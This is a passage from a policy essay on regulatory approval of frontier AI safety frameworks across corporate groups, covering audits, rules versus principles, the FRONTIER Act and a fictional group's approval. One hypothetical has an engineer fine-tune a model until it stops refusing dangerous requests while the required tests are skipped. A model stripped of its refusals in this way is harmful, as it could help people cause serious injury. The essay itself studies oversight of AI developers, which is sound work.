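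The auditor gives this report to the developer. AB 1405 does not require the developer to publish it or send it to the state. The developer can also agree with the auditor on a scope that covers Lab's staff and computers but not those of Overseas. An approval scheme would have to set the scope itself and include every company that holds a copy of a model.

### How an outside review could work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough. An approval scheme needs both, because the regulator would judge adequacy before approving the framework and reviewers would check compliance afterwards.

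They expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But staff may say nothing if they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a release, and a reviewer may be lenient to keep a large client. The evidence comes mainly from other industries, so we don't know how much reviews would help at AI companies.

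Outside reviews also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that companies log which files reviewers open, limit each reviewer's access and keep the most sensitive documents in secure rooms.

No type of firm has all the skills needed for a compliance review. The large accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, while organisations that test models understand the technology but have little experience of checking compliance. In the paper's most thorough option, a large accounting firm and specialists would review the company together once a year. They would examine technical evidence as well as documents and interviews, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. In the least demanding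 option, the company would commission a review when it chose, show the reviewers only high-level material such as board minutes, and not have to delay any actions.

Reviewers also have to turn vague promises into requirements they can check. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (which Homewood and colleagues use to mean the company's argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. That promise might become a requirement to name two people to monitor the safety case and to review the threats every quarter. If the regulator approved these checks along with the framework, the company could not later choose easier ones for its auditor.

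### Broad principles or detailed rules

A legislature could write a specific rule, such as "run these four tests before release", or a broad principle, such as "keep catastrophic risk acceptably low". According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology but are more expensive to enforce.

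Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outsiders closely monitor how developers apply them, and building up the regulator's expertise quickly. The requirements would probably become more detailed over time. This advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a policymaker who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

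The best argument for approving frameworks is that approval could make a general legal principle easier to enforce. The law could state the principle, each developer could propose specific tests that satisfy it, and the regulator could accept or reject the proposal. The approved tests would then bind that developer as firmly as a rule. A court deciding whether the developer had complied could look at those tests and would not have to decide what "acceptably low" risk means.

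The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, would partly provide for such approval. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license private verification organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and practices are adequate. A framework would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each was. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

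That is a more demanding test than an audit of whether a developer follows its own text. ARI's complaint that no law or proposal requires adequate safety practices is therefore too broad, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act arguably requires them already. But the FRONTIER Act places the duty to follow the framework on the developer alone, not on the rest of its group, even though it counts affiliates' revenue and AI spending toward the developer's size. It also defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns the developer directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

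### The fictional group applies for approval

Suppose the country where Parent and Lab are based adopts a ban on sharing weights. If a model crosses a biological threshold set by the regulator, Lab may not give the weights to any affiliate unless the regulator has approved the group's framework. Lab wants Overseas to fine-tune such a model.

Parent applies on behalf of the group. It submits the framework, a list of every company that will hold or use the model, and an agreement that Parent, Lab, Sales and Overseas have all signed. The agreement contains these terms:

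- Each company will follow the approved framework, even if Parent tells it not to.
- Lab may inspect Overseas's computers, cut off its access and require it to delete its copies.
- Parent will pay for harm caused by a breach at any company in the group, and will hold enough insurance or other assets to do so.
- Anyone physically injured because of a breach may sue Parent in its home courts.
- No company may leave the agreement while it still holds a copy of the model.

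The right to sue needs more thought here than in privacy law. A customer whose data Sales sends abroad is identifiable and has an interest to protect from the start, but the people whom a biological weapon might injure are unknown until an attack happens, and by then compensation is a poor remedy. The law could therefore also let a public body or a recognised safety organisation ask a court to stop a breach before anyone is hurt.

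The regulator finds two weaknesses in the draft. The group promises "appropriate testing" after fine-tuning, so the regulator has it replace those words with four named tests and a minimum score for each. The draft also lets Overseas download the weights. A court can order Overseas to delete a copy, but nobody can be certain that it has deleted every one. The regulator therefore requires Overseas to work on the model remotely, on computers that Lab controls. It then approves the framework for three years.

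Six months later, Lab wants to replace one of the tests with a harder one. It makes the change at once and informs the regulator. Parent then asks to lower the minimum score on another test because a rival has released a similar model. Lowering it would weaken the framework, so the old minimum applies until the regulator agrees.

In the second year, an engineer at Overseas fine-tunes the model, and it stops refusing dangerous requests. Her manager skips the four tests and lets 30 colleagues use the result. Lab's logs contain the training run but no test results, and a colleague reports the matter to the regulator. Lab cuts off Overseas within a day, as the framework requires, and preserves the records for the investigation.

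Parent promised that every company would follow the framework, and Overseas did not, so the regulator suspends Overseas's part of the approval and fines Parent. The regulator does not have to prove that Overseas is a developer, pierce the corporate veil or persuade a foreign court to fine Overseas. The law could expressly base the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover, which would avoid the EU's uncertainty on this point. Lab can keep selling the original model through Sales because the breach did not affect that model.

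If a user at Overseas had helped a criminal make a toxin with the altered model, the people injured could sue Parent, but they would still have to show that the breach probably contributed to their injuries. The law could make this easier by shifting part of the burden of proof to Parent, as binding corporate rules do with the company that accepts liability.

### Would approved standards become out of date?

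Accenture waited years for regulators to approve its privacy rules, whereas Anthropic can revise its safety policy several times in a year. If an AI regulator took as long, developers would be following tests designed for models no longer in use.

A rule like the NRC's would solve much of this problem. A group could strengthen its framework immediately and would need permission only to weaken it. But some changes are hard to classify. A new test may catch some dangers better and others worse, and the group will usually be the first to judge whether the change weakens the framework. The regulator would have to inspect a sample of those judgements and penalise dishonest ones. An expiry date would also force both sides to review the whole text every few years.

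### Does any regulator know enough?

The European Commission has few staff to evaluate models, and companies can usually pay AI specialists far more than a government can. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same problem in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. The law would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as the evaluator's staff and equipment allowed. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's proposal, modelled on the FAA, which would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

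There are only about five frontier laboratories, so a regulator would receive few applications. Khan argues that with so few companies, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. ARI would also have the government do the assessments at first, then transfer some of the work to approved private firms once a healthy market exists. Applicants' fees could cover the cost.

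The law would still have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Approval by default would give a company a reason to overwhelm the regulator with documents. Refusal by default would let the regulator stop a project by doing nothing, but this does less damage if approval is required only for sharing weights, because Lab can continue its own work while it waits.

### Could the companies capture the regulator?

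A regulator that depends on companies for expertise may come to see safety as they do. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. AI developers already want a large part in setting their standards. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry practices developed alongside government oversight, which they say could prevent a race to the bottom.

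Their knowledge is useful, and SB 813 broadens the expertise by requiring working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. Khan would protect binding standards from undue influence through public consultation and a duty to give reasons for each change. An AI regulator could also publish its reasons for approving a framework and have a second authority check the draft decision, as European privacy regulators do. These steps would make favouritism easier to detect, but a company would still have an advantage if only it understood its models.

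### Would companies promise less?

If approval makes every sentence of a framework binding, a lawyer will advise the group to remove as many sentences as possible. The separate compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have written are an early sign of this.

Under SB 53, a developer can adopt a thin framework and still comply. Under an approval scheme, the regulator could reject such a framework and withhold the permission the group wanted. These decisions would be fairer and more consistent if the regulator first published a minimum standard. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggests common risk levels, each with examples of what a model at that level can do and the action a developer must take. He compares this with US bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve supplied the economic scenarios for stress tests but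 let banks use their own models to predict the effects.

A minimum standard would rule out the weakest frameworks, but most companies might then commit to no more than the minimum. The regulator could raise the minimum as safety practices improved, using the best existing precautions as evidence of what is practicable. A company that introduced a good safeguard would then lose little by writing it into its framework, because its rivals might soon have to adopt it too.

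### What if the breach happens abroad?

The regulator cannot send inspectors to Overseas without its consent or the help of the local authorities. Overseas gives that consent in the agreement, and because Parent is liable, the regulator can fine a company in its own country. Giving Overseas remote access helps even more, because Lab can cut off that access without a foreign court's help.

If a foreign government's law compelled Overseas to hand over a copy of the weights, the agreement would be no defence. Lab could refuse to send any more models, but it could not recover that copy. The regulator would therefore have to examine each country's law before approving a transfer there, as companies already do for personal data. It might refuse to let the weights of the most dangerous models go abroad at all.

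A group could also move Parent and Lab to a country without such a scheme. The ban on sharing weights would then no longer apply to them, and the regulator could reach the group only through its sales. The regulator could forbid Sales to offer the group's models in the regulator's country until the whole group had an approved framework. That would turn a narrow rule about affiliates into a condition for entering the market, and it would have little effect on a group willing to do without that country's customers.
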